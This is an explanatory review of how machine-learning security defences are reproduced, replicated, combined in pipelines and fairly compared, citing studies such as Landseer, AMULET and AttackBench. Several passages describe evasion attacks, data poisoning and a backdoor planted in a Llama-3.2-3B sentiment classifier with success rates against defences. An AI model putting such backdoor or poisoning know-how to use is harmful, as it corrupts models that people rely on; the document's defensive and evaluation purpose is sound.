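# Replicable and Composable Evaluation of Machine-Learning Security Defences

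## Pipelines, defences and the two requirements

A machine-learning defence reduces a model's exposure to a specific risk. The usual risks are evasion (someone alters an input so that the model gives a wrong output), poisoning (someone corrupts the training data), data leakage (someone uses the model to extract information about its training data) and model theft. Researchers usually test a new defence alone, against the one risk it targets, in code they wrote for the purpose. An organisation that runs a model often faces several of these risks at once, and it rarely has the same data, model and software as the researchers.

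A machine-learning pipeline is an automated sequence that prepares data, trains a model, tests it, deploys it and monitors it afterwards. Practitioners call this way of working MLOps, short for machine-learning operations. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on such systems, traces the idea to 2015 and quotes a description of it as an assembly line for models. The comparison is fair because each step works on the output of the one before. According to the survey, most earlier reviews of machine-learning security treat each phase as independent, even though early design decisions shape later risks. Calefato, Lanubile and Quaranta (2024) point out in *Security Risks and Best Practices of MLOps* that weaknesses can also arise outside the model, in the sensors that collect the data or in the monitoring tools.

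### One classifier, four stages

*Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when defences run together on an image classifier. It uses CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, and ResNet-20, a small neural network that can learn to classify them. The framework, built at Purdue University, groups defences by the stage at which they act. A protected pipeline has one defence from the framework's collection at each stage.

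Defences at the pre-training stage take in a dataset and output a dataset before any training begins. (In writing about language models, "pre-training" instead means the first and largest training run.) One example is an outlier-removal method that Yue Zhao and Maciej Hryniewicki published in 2018. It looks for training records that differ from the rest, on the reasoning that poisoned records often do. Sharma and colleagues set its contamination rate, the expected share of outliers, at 0.1, which would remove about 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

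The in-training stage takes a dataset and a model design and returns a trained model. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights, θ, until the average error on the images is small. Adversarial training adds a search. For each image x with label y, the procedure first looks for the change d, no larger than some limit r, that does the most damage, and then adjusts the weights to cope with it:

minimise over θ: the average of ( maximum over ‖d‖ ≤ r of loss(θ, x + d, y) )

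The version in the Purdue collection, by Hongyang Zhang and colleagues (2019), combines the ordinary error on the clean image with a penalty for any change in the prediction when the image is slightly altered. The weight on that penalty, 6 in the Purdue settings, sets the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and robustness.

The post-training stage takes a trained model and some data and produces a modified model. One example is pruning a model to remove a backdoor, which is a hidden rule the model has learned from poisoned data, such as answering "frog" for any photograph with a certain small pattern in the corner. Yige Li and colleagues (2023) try to find the neurons that carry such a rule and remove them.

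Deployment defences act on a model's inputs and outputs once it is in use. Ownership fingerprinting, as Pratyush Maini and colleagues proposed it in 2021, gives the owner evidence of theft afterwards but does not prevent it. The method compares a suspect model with the original and looks for shared traits that an independently trained model would lack, such as similar boundaries between classes. Sharma and colleagues ran it with 100 fingerprints and a significance level of 0.01, which means accepting a 1% chance of flagging an independently trained model as stolen.

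### The defence families and their metrics

The Purdue study and *AMULET* (2025) both group pruning and outlier removal into one family of defences. *AMULET*, by Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, describes a software library for testing how defences affect risks. Pruning and outlier removal both counter poisoned data, but at different stages of the pipeline. Most families likewise include defences at more than one stage.

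DP-SGD is the standard way to train with differential privacy. At each training step the procedure clips the influence of every single record to a fixed maximum and then adds random noise. The result is a mathematical guarantee. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one record, M is the training procedure and S is any set of possible outcomes, then

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. A smaller ε (epsilon) makes the two cases harder to tell apart, so the guarantee is stronger. At ε = 1 the factor e^ε is about 2.7. Sharma and colleagues set a target of 50, where the factor is about 5 × 10²¹. A bound that loose rules out next to nothing, and any protection that remains has to show up in measured attacks. This is why testers also run membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data.

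Watermarking, like fingerprinting, is used to prove ownership, but the owner has to add the evidence. Typically, the owner puts a few unusual, marked records into the training data, which the model memorises and the owner can later test for. Group-fairness methods rebalance the data or change the training objective so that different groups receive similar outcomes. Explanation methods try to show which features of an input led to a decision. Researchers test fairness and explanation methods alongside security defences because the same model often has to satisfy all of these demands, even though neither is security in the narrow sense.

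| Family | Risk | Metric | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Evasion | Robust accuracy: share of perturbed inputs that the model still classifies correctly | Higher |
| Outlier removal, pruning | Poisoning and backdoors | Attack success rate | Lower |
| | | Area under the ROC curve: how well the method separates outliers from normal records | Higher |
| DP-SGD | Data leakage | ε | Lower |
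| | | Success of membership inference | Lower |
| Watermarking | Model theft | Share of watermarks the owner recovers | Higher |
| Fingerprinting | Model theft | Confidence that a suspect model carries the fingerprint | Higher |
| Group fairness | Bias | Demographic parity: whether groups get positive outcomes at equal rates | Closer to equal |
| Explanation | Opacity | How accurately the explanation reflects the model's behaviour | Higher |

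These numbers have no common scale, so a robust accuracy of 50% can't be meaningfully compared with or added to a watermark recovery of 50%. The outcome of a pipeline with four defences is therefore a list of results, with accuracy on clean test images followed by at least one figure for each defence. Each figure also depends on a threat model, which is what the testers assumed about the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities.

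### Reproducible and replicable

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, swapped its definitions of "replicated" and "reproduced" in 2020. Suppose a group downloads the code and data behind a published defence, runs them and gets the published robust accuracy. Under the rules ACM applied until 14 May 2020, that rerun could earn the paper a "Results Replicated" badge, according to ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020). Under the next version of the rules, the badge for the same check is "Results Reproduced". ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that the society made the swap on the advice of a standards body, the National Information Standards Organization, to bring computing into line with other sciences. ACM did not update documents that already carried badges, so a 2019 paper marked "replicated" and a 2021 paper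 marked "reproduced" may have passed the same check.

The swap brought ACM's definitions closer to those in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). In that report, reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and replicability means getting consistent results across studies that each obtained their own data. ACM's definition of replication still differs slightly, because it requires the second team to develop its own artifacts (code, data, scripts). Running the original code on a new set of photographs is therefore close to replication in the Academies' sense, but it is not replication in ACM's. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) calls this case adaptability.

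Security researchers have added to the confusion between reproducibility and replicability. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) reran the code of machine-learning papers from the leading security conferences, explicitly using the Academies' definitions. Their best-known figure is 20%, which *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) gives as the share of tested code repositories that produced the published results. This is a measure of reproducibility, but Sharma and colleagues cite it as the share of papers that were "replicable", even though they carefully separate the two terms in their own tests.

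From here on, a defence is reproducible if its original code and data give the reported results within a stated tolerance. It is replicable if it gives consistent results with different data or modified code. This is the Purdue usage. It suits people who want to use a defence in their own setting because it counts the fresh-photographs case as replication.

Whether a rerun counts as matching the reported result depends on the tolerance. Sharma and colleagues allow a deviation of 3%. In a later study, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (2025), Olszewski, Lu and colleagues accept anything within 10% of the claimed figure. If a paper reports a robust accuracy of 50% and the rerun gives 46%, the result is within the 10% tolerance but not the 3% one.

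Reproducibility and replicability do not guarantee each other. The adversarial-training code in the four-stage example depends on CUDA 9, an obsolete version of Nvidia's software for graphics processors, so the Purdue team could not reproduce the original result as published, but they replicated it with modified code. An outlier-removal method from 2019 gave its published results on its own datasets, but these did not carry over to CIFAR-10. Reproduction also does not expose faulty code, as Olszewski and colleagues mention in a footnote, because rerunning the code gives the same faulty answer.

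Replicability is the more useful of the two for a practitioner, but researchers have studied it less than one might hope. Raff and colleagues sorted 101 papers on scientific rigour in machine learning by their main concern. About 17% dealt with reproducing results from the original code and data. Only 4% dealt with adaptability, which is roughly whether the code works on a practitioner's own data. They call this neglect one of the field's most glaring shortfalls.

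### Two kinds of composability

A defence can work well on its own and still be useless in a given pipeline. Sharma and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens.

A defence is structurally composable if the preceding pipeline step can supply its input and the next step can use its output. The outlier-removal code above returns a 1 for each training image suspected of being an outlier and a 0 for every other image. The training step expects images, so it cannot use this output directly. A small wrapper that deletes the images marked 1 and saves the rest would connect the two steps. A wrapper cannot help with a program that prints only a final score, even if the program is fully reproducible, because the next step cannot use the score.

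Defences have qualitative composability if, once connected, they can run together without a significant loss of accuracy or protection. "Significant" needs a number here as well, and the Purdue team treats a change of less than 2% in a metric as negligible and one of more than 5% as severe. An interaction is any change that one defence causes in another's effect. It is called a conflict if it is harmful and an alignment if it is harmless or helpful. An isolated evaluation tests one defence alone, so testers need a combined evaluation, with the other defences and pipeline steps in place, to find out which of these a pair produces.

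Descriptions of two defences are also an unreliable guide to whether they will clash. Sharma and colleagues ran watermarking and outlier removal together before training and measured no loss in either, although one would expect a clash because a watermark usually consists of odd training records, which outlier removal deletes.

Structural composability depends mostly on file formats and software, and an engineer can often repair it in an afternoon. A finding about qualitative composability applies only to the particular defences, settings and model tested. It also depends on what the testers measured. If a study reports only the fingerprint's score, combining the two defences may still have weakened the adversarial training.

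### Why a ranking needs both

Published comparisons mostly end in a table with the best score in bold. Choosing a defence to deploy from such a table assumes, among other things, that the scores would hold when other people run the evaluation and when the data changes. Suppose defence A has a robust accuracy of 55% and defence B has 50% (the numbers are invented). If each score can vary by three points, A could score 52% and B 53%, reversing their order even before either defence is added to a real pipeline.

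Even if the scores recur, choosing between A and B by those scores assumes that each one stays about the same when the defence is combined with the rest of the pipeline. Suppose adding the pruning step lowers A's score by nine points, to 46%, and B's by two, to 48%. B now scores higher, although the original test was correct for the setting it measured, which did not include the practitioner's pruning step.

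Interactions do not always change a ranking. If every candidate loses the same five points, the order stays the same. More generally, if A scores higher than B in isolation, A stays ahead unless its loss exceeds B's by at least the gap between their scores. A practitioner who has only the isolated scores does not know the losses, and so cannot tell whether the ranking will hold. Even if it does, the scores themselves may change, and a defence that ranks first with 20% robust accuracy may not be worth the training time it requires.

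So a ranking can guide deployment only if its scores are replicable in the practitioner's setting and the defences are composable with the rest of the pipeline. Both conditions sometimes fail in practice. Sharma and colleagues could bring only 11 of the 35 techniques they surveyed into their framework, and they report that adversarial training conflicts with both the pruning and the fingerprinting from the four-stage example.

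Testing defences in isolation still has advantages. It requires fewer runs. Four defences need one run each plus one without any defence, while every possible subset of the four makes sixteen pipelines, and varying the order of defences within a stage adds more. The 11 defences in the Purdue study gave more than 700 combinations. An isolated test also makes a drop in score easier to explain, because only one defence could have caused it. And a researcher with a new idea needs to know whether it works at all before testing it in combination with other defences.

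Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. Their framework requires a standalone result for every defence before it enters a combination, because without one nobody can tell whether a later drop comes from the combination or from code that was already unstable. An organisation that faces a single risk, and whose pipeline does little else to the data or the model, may reasonably stop at that standalone result.

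Combined evaluation also has a weakness. Its results are more specific than those of isolated evaluation, because each comes from one mix of defences in one setting. The Purdue combinations all ran on one dataset with one small network. Defences that conflict on CIFAR-10 may not conflict on medical scans. Findings about combinations therefore need replication at least as much as the scores of single defences do.

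## Reproducing a published defence before comparing it

A fair comparison of two defences starts by running each one alone in its original setting. Otherwise, a low score may only mean that the code has stopped working properly since publication, and the tester may reject a good method.

### The procedure

The tester first looks for the official artifact released by the defence's authors. When a paper had no link, Olszewski and colleagues searched the web for its title and checked the authors' websites, and in one case they found the only link in a Twitter thread. In their 2025 follow-up, they found 56 dead links, more than half of them to recent work. If there is no official artifact, the tester can use a third party's version but should note this, because any mismatch may then come from the rewrite. If there is no third-party version either, the tester can rebuild the method from the text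 of the paper. Raff tried this for 255 machine-learning papers and succeeded with 62%.

The next step is to reproduce the environment: the versions of the programming language, libraries and graphics software, and as far as possible the hardware. *Forging Tree-Ring* (2026), which reproduces an attack that forges watermarks in AI-generated images, compares its environment with the original. The original team used a dedicated 48 GB graphics card and 32-bit precision, while the reproduction used two shared cards with less than 15 GB each and ran the target model in 16-bit precision. If the results differ, readers can use such a list to identify likely causes. It is also sensible to run the code in isolation from production systems, because Rani and Rossow found insecure code patterns in many of the 509 artifacts they examined from leading security venues, according to *Research Methodologies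 for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026).

The tester then runs the original experiment with the same dataset, model, parameters and metric. If the code fails, the tester should change as little as possible to make it run. The Purdue team updated old packages, Python versions and function calls but did not change the method, then checked that the original experiment still gave the published result.

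The tester needs to fix a tolerance before comparing the result with the reported figure, since almost any gap can look small to someone who hopes for a match. Sharma and colleagues chose 3% because, in their experience, results vary by about that much between runs, due to things like rounding differences between graphics cards and small changes in libraries. They don't say whether they mean percentage points or a percentage of the reported value. For a reported robust accuracy of 50%, three percentage points would allow 47% to 53%, while 3% of the value would allow only 48.5% to 51.5%.

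Finally, the tester changes the dataset or the model and runs the defence again. Changing only one at a time is best, so that a drop has only one possible cause. This step can be hard even with verified code. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* covers 97 artifacts that independent evaluators had already used to reproduce a paper's key claims. ISI's *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (2026), an account from the researchers' own institute, reports that even these left significant room for improvement in reuse.

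### The reproduction record

For each candidate defence, Sharma and colleagues keep a reproduction record that a person or an automated agent can fill in. The record has three parts, illustrated here with the outlier-removal method from the four-stage pipeline.

| Part | Fields | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact metadata | Paper or artifact source, code address, defence family, intended stage, supported datasets, software requirements, reported figures to match | Outlier removal, pre-training stage |
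| Reproducibility outcome | Whether the code runs, and which reported figure the rerun matched | Runs and matches |
| Structural interface | Input, output, extra files, parameters, and any limits on dataset format, saved models or software versions | Takes a dataset and returns a 0 or 1 for each record; contamination rate 0.1, 20 estimators |

The reproducibility outcome gives the tester a standalone baseline. Suppose a paper reports a robust accuracy of 50%, and the defence scores 41% after the tester adds a pruning step (again, the numbers are invented). Without a standalone run, pruning seems to have lowered robust accuracy by nine points. If the defence alone scores 42% on the tester's machine, eight of those points were missing before pruning, and the remaining one is below the 2% that the Purdue team treats as negligible.

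The team measures this baseline twice, once outside its framework and once inside it, with no other defence in the pipeline. Both runs have to match the target figures. The run inside the framework is needed because the framework may convert data formats between steps, and a faulty conversion could lower a score just as a conflict between defences would.

### From 35 papers to 11 defences

The Purdue team put 35 papers through this process. In the main text of their study, the numbers fall as follows.

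| Reason for dropping papers | Dropped | Left |
|---|---|---|
| (Papers surveyed) | | 35 |
| No public artifact | 11 | 24 |
| Written for tabular data | 4 | 20 |
| Irrecoverable bugs | 6 | 14 |
| Replicable, but not integrated | 3 | 11 |

Twenty-four of the 35 papers dropped out, but this does not mean that 24 defences failed. The largest group, 11 papers, dropped out before anyone had run any code. The four tabular methods, which all concern fairness, dropped out only because the framework handles images. A bank that wants to make its loan decisions fairer might well start with those four.

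The study's appendix has a table with a reason for each paper, and it does not quite fit the main text. It has 37 rows instead of 35. It also puts only two losses down to irrecoverable problems in the code: a 2020 method for tracing training data and a 2023 method for generating private synthetic images. Another four papers appear there as successfully reproduced, but with other problems:

- the 2019 outlier-removal method, whose results did not carry over to CIFAR-10;
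- a differential-privacy method from 2020, which came with too little guidance on how to use it in a pipeline;
- an explanation method from 2017, which lacked files the team needed for CIFAR-10;
- a watermarking method from 2018, which relies on such old versions of PyTorch and CUDA that the team found it hard to package.

These four and the two with code problems are probably the six that the main text attributes to bugs. If so, that explanation is too harsh on the four, because their code runs and might still be useful to a practitioner with different data or more patience.

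The appendix table also includes a different kind of failure, in which the team could not reproduce the results of IBM's differential-privacy library. On CIFAR-10, models trained with the library reached less than 50% accuracy with one type of network and about 35% with another. Random guessing would give 10%, so the models had learned something, but they were not accurate enough to be worth protecting.

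The main text describes the 14 remaining defences as both reproducible and replicable, but according to the appendix, the team never reproduced two of the defences it later used. One is the adversarial training that needs CUDA 9. The other is DP-SGD, which failed with the larger ResNet-18 network because of a compatibility problem with the privacy library Opacus, but worked with ResNet-20 after a change to the network's normalisation layers. It is therefore safer to describe the 14 only as replicable.

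The main text does not explain why three replicable defences were left out. According to the appendix, two of them, both versions of adversarial training, were left out because they depend on a software framework that does not work with the other tools.

### Larger counts of what still runs

Thirty-five papers are too few to say much about the field. Olszewski and colleagues did a far larger study in 2023, covering 744 papers from the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. They included every paper they could find that involved training and evaluating a machine-learning model. Many of these papers are about malware detection or password guessing, so the results describe machine learning in security generally, not defences in particular.

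The team first found that only 298 papers (40%) came with code and only 312 fully described their models' settings. The team then tried to run the code, allowing at most one hour of debugging and ten hours of training for each artifact. A result counted as reproduced if it came within 5% of the claimed figure. All this took about eight person-years.

Of the artifacts, 56% failed to run and 20% reproduced the published results. The rest ran but did not reproduce them. One paper claimed a performance gain, but its experimental code only printed "DONE!". Missing or outdated packages were the most common obstacle.

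The time limits probably made the results look worse, because some models needed months of training and an expert might have fixed some of the code in an afternoon. But the team always recorded the most favourable outcome it could get. It also ran most artifacts only once, although scores vary with the random seed.

A 2025 study by Olszewski and colleagues covered papers on all topics from four applied security conferences. Of 2,009 papers, 579 had artifacts, and 35% of the artifacts ran. Only 3.9% of the papers had an artifact that reproduced their results, even with the looser tolerance of 10%. Part of the reason is that many artifacts were never meant to reproduce results. Depending on the conference, only 26% to 48% of them included the paper's experiment, and many of the others were tools or bare implementations.

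More recent results on availability are better. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, audited research that uses language models to check whether suspected software vulnerabilities are real. Of 104 papers from 2023 to 2026, 59 had an artifact he could access. He ran a sample of 18 exactly as released, and 10 completed the workflow their authors described. Repairing only the environment allowed one more to complete it. These rates are rough because the sample is small, and they come from a neighbouring field. Chen's method of scoring each artifact before and after repairs is still worth copying, because it separates the quality of the release from the skill of the person who repaired it.

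Chen also distinguishes between code that produces a signal and code whose signal means what the authors claim. For some of his cases, he therefore checked the result after the software was patched, because a test that still reports a hole after the repair hasn't detected anything. The same check works for defences. If robust accuracy doesn't change when the tester switches the defence off, the defence was not responsible for the score.

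### Why 40% is not twice as good as 20%

Sharma and colleagues found about 40% of papers replicable, and they compare this with about 20% in the older study by Olszewski and colleagues. The two percentages have different denominators and the teams tested different things, so the gap does not show that defences are twice as reliable as the rest of the field.

| | Sharma and colleagues | Olszewski and colleagues |
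|---|---|---|
| Papers | 35 | 744 |
| Papers with public code | 24 | 298 |
| Papers that passed | 14 | 59 |
| What counted as passing | Consistent results, possibly with modified code or other data | The published result from the original code and data |
| Tolerance | 3% | 5% |
| Time for repairs | No stated limit | One hour |
| Passed, as a share of all papers | 40% | 8% |
| Passed, as a share of papers with code | 58% | 20% |

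The 40% is a share of all papers, including those without code, while the 20% is a share of code repositories. With the same denominator, the gap is wider, at 40% against 8% of all papers, or 58% against 20% of code repositories. (The figure of 59 is the sum of the counts for the four conferences.) *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) also recalculates the older data and gets roughly 18% of all papers, but it counts every paper whose code runs, whatever the output.

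Even the corrected gap doesn't show that defences are more reliable. The Purdue team picked papers to represent each family of defences, mostly from machine-learning conferences, and several are classics that other people have used for years. The Florida team took whatever four security conferences had published. The Purdue test included modifying the code, whereas the Florida team allowed only an hour to get each artifact running. The Purdue test is stricter only in its tolerance. A real comparison would require putting a random sample of defences through both tests, which no one seems to have done.

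### Handing the rerun to an AI agent

Software might be able to do some of these eight person-years of work. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, by David Heye and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University, describes an agent built on a language model. The agent receives the paper, the code and any instructions, and works in a fresh, isolated environment. It issues a command, reads the output, and uses any error message to choose the next command. It stops when the code runs or when it has nothing left to try. In the second case, it leaves a log for a human expert.

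The researchers tried it on the artifacts from the 2023 Florida study, and it prepared a working environment for 28% of those that people had managed to run. Such an agent can save time when it succeeds, but its failure is only weak evidence that an artifact is broken, because it also failed on most of the working ones. Newer language models may well do better.

The whole toolkit, which also rates papers from their text, correctly classified over 72% of papers as reproducible or not. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many of the papers were reproducible. Always answering "no" would have been right for about 80% of the 298 repositories in the Florida study.

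The Purdue team used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to help replicate some of its defences and then checked all the generated code by hand. This more modest division of labour seems reasonable for now, because an agent may change the method to get a program running, and the rerun would then test a different defence.

### Reading a mismatch

A mismatch is a failure to reproduce if the data, code, model and metric were all the same and the result still fell outside the tolerance. If any of these changed, the rerun measured something different, so its result does not contradict the original paper, though it may still be bad news for the practitioner.

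Before using their AMULET library to study defences, Waheed and colleagues ran its attacks on undefended models and compared the results with those of the original papers. For a standard evasion attack on CIFAR-10, earlier work had reported that a ResNet model kept a robust accuracy of 0.8% to 3.5%, and they got 3.8% in a comparable set-up. This is 0.3 percentage points above the top of the published range, or about 9% in relative terms, so it passes a tolerance of three points but fails one of 3% of the published value. Tolerances in points make more sense for figures this close to zero, since the attack defeats the model on more than 96% of images in both cases.

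On CelebA, a collection of about 202,000 celebrity photographs, the same attack left a robust accuracy of 8.6% to 10%. Waheed and colleagues suspect that the larger dataset made the models more robust. That is possible, but they also used a different type of network and a task with two classes instead of ten. They would have to undo these changes one at a time to find out which mattered.

The gap from earlier results is much larger for model theft, but the tasks were different. The usual measure is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the stolen model gives the same answer as the original. Earlier work on CelebA reported at most about 81%, and AMULET reached about 94%. The earlier researchers combined three facial attributes into a problem with eight classes, while AMULET used only two classes. Waheed and colleagues think the earlier models were also more overfitted, meaning that they had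 memorised too much of their training data.

The two fidelity figures are barely comparable. In AMULET's test with the VGG19 network, the original and the stolen model were each right about 91.4% of the time. Even if they never made a mistake on the same photograph, they would both be right, and therefore agree, on about 82.8% of photographs. Models this accurate could not have had a fidelity of 81% on this task. The extra 13 points are therefore not evidence that AMULET's attack is better or that the older result was wrong.

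A close match can also mislead. The original membership inference attack had a reported balanced accuracy of 63.8%, and AMULET's version reached 60.7%. But the original identified 8.4% of training records while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of other records, whereas AMULET's identified 2.7% at a much easier false-alarm rate of 1%. AMULET's version is therefore considerably weaker at identifying records with confidence, which is what a real attacker would care about. A defence tested against it could appear to protect privacy better than it does. The two experiments used different models, so this isn't strictly a failed reproduction, but it is a reason to check the attack before relying on it.

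The results for attribute inference, an attack that guesses a hidden trait such as race or sex, show why the tolerance should be set first. On census records, Waheed and colleagues report about 65% for race and 59% for sex, and say these closely match the original 56% and 58%. The race figure is nine points off, yet elsewhere in the paper they use five points as the limit for normal variation.

Explanations for a mismatch need testing too, as Hwang and colleagues did when they reproduced Tree-Ring, a method for watermarking AI-generated images. Their results for unaltered images came close to the published ones, which suggests that their set-up worked. For rotated images, the score for detecting the watermark (area under the ROC curve) was 0.463 instead of the published 0.935, where guessing would give 0.5. *Forging Tree-Ring* reports that they traced this to the watermark's location in the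 model's internal representation, which does not rotate when the finished picture does. They then confirmed the effect with other versions of the model and other settings.

Sometimes the original setting no longer exists. *The Reproducibility Revolution* (2025), from the University of Florida's cybersecurity institute, FICS, points out that exact reproduction can be impossible in fields that depend on time. For example, the websites used to test a scam filter may have vanished within weeks. The record should then list the result as "not reproducible, original data unavailable", and the tester can go straight to a run on current data, as long as nobody later treats the new score as confirming the published one.

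## Making two defences comparable

The published scores of two defences can both be reproducible and still not be comparable, because they may come from different tests. To rank the defences, a tester has to hold six things fixed: the threat model, the attack and the effort behind it, the training recipe, the dataset and model, the metric, and the number of runs. If one of these differs, part of the gap between the scores comes from that difference, and the tester can't tell how much from the scores alone.

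### The threat model

For evasion, the threat model has to state how much the attacker may change an image. A common rule limits how much any single pixel may change, often to 8/255, or about 3% of the range from black to white. Another limits the total change across the image. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports a best robust accuracy of 56.8% for models trained on CIFAR-10 under the pixel limit and 71.6% under the total limit. The higher score does not show that the second model is better defended, because the two models faced attackers with different limits.

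How much an attacker may change each input matters just as much. Waheed and colleagues attacked an undefended model trained on census records, and its robust accuracy fell from 74% with a limit of 0.01 to 44% with 0.03 and 21% with 0.1.

With poisoning, the equivalent of the allowance is the number of records the attacker can corrupt, and changing that number can reverse the ranking of two defences. Waheed and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama-3.2-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model they had adapted to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative. They tested DP-SGD and ONION as defences against it. ONION deletes words that another language model scores as out of place. The table gives the attack success rates.

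| Poisoned training sentences | No defence | ONION | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 (0.1%) | 98–99% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| 673 (1%) | About 100% | 8.1% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 (5%) | 100% | 8.3% | 98.6% |

A tester who tried only 67 poisoned sentences would prefer DP-SGD. At 3,367 it does almost nothing, because limiting each record's influence doesn't stop thousands of records that all push the model the same way. ONION's result was steady, but the trigger was an odd string of letters, which is what ONION is designed to detect. A less conspicuous trigger might give different results.

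When two papers assume different attackers, the tester should run both defences against the attacker the practitioner expects. If the practitioner is unsure which attacker to expect, testing against attackers of several strengths is more informative than testing against one.

### The attack and its effort

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit, because a better attack might succeed on some of the images where the tested attacks failed.

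Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested one adversarially trained network against three attacks in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. Its robust accuracy was 60.1% against RayS, which has no access to the model's internals, and 56.6% against ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, PGD uses the model's gradient to find the small change to the image that raises the error most, then makes that change within the permitted limit. Robust accuracy was lowest, at 52.2%, against AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. A defence tested with RayS could therefore appear about eight points better than an identical one tested with AutoAttack.

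A stronger attack also doesn't lower every score by the same amount. Pang and colleagues tried a variant of adversarial training that stops the search for damaging changes early. The variant raised accuracy on clean images from 82.5% to 86.6% and barely changed robust accuracy against PGD, which went from 53.6% to 53.2%. Against AutoAttack, the stronger attack, it lowered robust accuracy from 48.5% to 46.0%.

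#### From fixed attacks to adaptive ones

Many early defences withstood the attacks of their day but failed against later ones. Rice and colleagues include several methods for detecting altered images among them. They also cite a 2018 finding by Anish Athalye and colleagues that many defences relied on obscured gradients. An attack like PGD uses the gradient to search for images that fool the model. If a defence makes the gradient useless, the search fails, but those images still exist, and someone who knows about the defence can look for them another way. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called adaptive.

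In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues set out principles for rigorous testing. They recommend that researchers first consider why they are testing a defence, because the harm an attacker could do, and how they would do it, depend on the application. Later researchers credit the paper with a simple check, in which the attack may change the image without limit. The attack should then succeed every time, and if it doesn't, the attack is faulty. Florian Tramèr and colleagues studied adaptive attacks in 2020, and Pang and colleagues cite their work as evidence that label smoothing, a training trick that adds little computation, gives no lasting protection when combined with ordinary training.

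Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and two testers may design attacks of very different quality. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced a standard alternative called AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. They ran AutoAttack on dozens of published defences and ranked the results. RobustBench, a standard benchmark with a public collection of models, followed in 2021.

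RobustBench removes much of the variation between testers, but Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) object in *AttackBench* that it tests at a single, arbitrary perturbation size, so its ranking may not hold at others. A more fundamental limit is that a fixed set of attacks cannot be adapted to defences invented after the set was chosen. An AutoAttack score is a good basis for comparing two defences of a familiar type, such as two versions of adversarial training. If either defence works in a new way, the tester also needs an adaptive attack for it, and should spend similar effort attacking each.

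#### The same attack in different libraries

Even two tests that name the same attack may have run different implementations of it. For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks from six public libraries and the original authors, and ran them against nine models. They limited each attack to 2,000 passes through the model per image. Counting passes is fairer than counting steps because some attacks restart several times or tune themselves as they run, and so use more passes for the same number of steps.

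They score each attack by its "optimality". For every image, they take the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found, which gives an estimate of the best possible attack. They then plot robust accuracy against perturbation size for the attack in question and for this best attack, and compare the areas under the two curves:

optimality = (ρ × ε₀ − area for this attack) / (ρ × ε₀ − area for the best attack)

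Here ρ is the model's accuracy on clean images, and ε₀ (unrelated to the ε of differential privacy) is the size at which the best attack succeeds on every image. An optimality of 1 means the attack matches the best one throughout, and 0 means it never succeeds within ε₀.

On CIFAR-10, under one of the perturbation rules, the APGD attack had an optimality of 90.9% in its original version and 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a widely used library. By default, ART starts the attack from five random points instead of one, so it used up its passes before it could look for smaller changes. When the size of the change is unlimited, the success rates are almost the same, at 100% for the original and 98.8% for ART. Part of the gap in optimality comes from the cap on passes, so a tester with more computing time might see a smaller gap.

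Always using an attack's original code is also unreliable. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the original APGD code had an optimality of 39.1% under the pixel limit, while the version in another library, AdvLib, had 97%. The two versions used different formulas for the error that the attack tries to increase. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary, therefore advises practitioners to audit an attack's code before relying on it. Comparing two defences requires, at minimum, running the same version of the same library with the same settings on both.

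### The training recipe

The recipe covers every training setting outside the defence itself, including how long training runs, how large the steps are and how many images are in each batch. Differences in the recipe can account for the whole gain that a paper credits to a new defence.

Rice and colleagues demonstrated this with TRADES, the version of adversarial training in the Purdue collection. The TRADES paper had reported a robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, which researchers generally regarded as a real advance over plain adversarial training. Rice and colleagues trained a model with plain adversarial training and tested it throughout the run. Its robust accuracy reached 56.8% soon after the first planned cut in the step size, then fell steadily to 48.6% by the end. They call this robust overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training images while its robustness on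 new ones declines. TRADES also fell, to 49.4%, when they trained it to the end, and the published TRADES figure came from a model saved earlier.

With the network and attack from the TRADES paper, plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% robust accuracy, slightly above TRADES. Comparing one defence stopped early with another trained to the end would have shown a gap of about eight points due only to when training stopped.

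Early stopping inflates the final score if the tester uses the test images to choose when to stop. Rice and colleagues instead made that choice using 1,000 training images they had set aside. With a smaller network, the model chosen this way scored 53.1%, only 0.2 percentage points below the 53.3% for the best model chosen on the test set.

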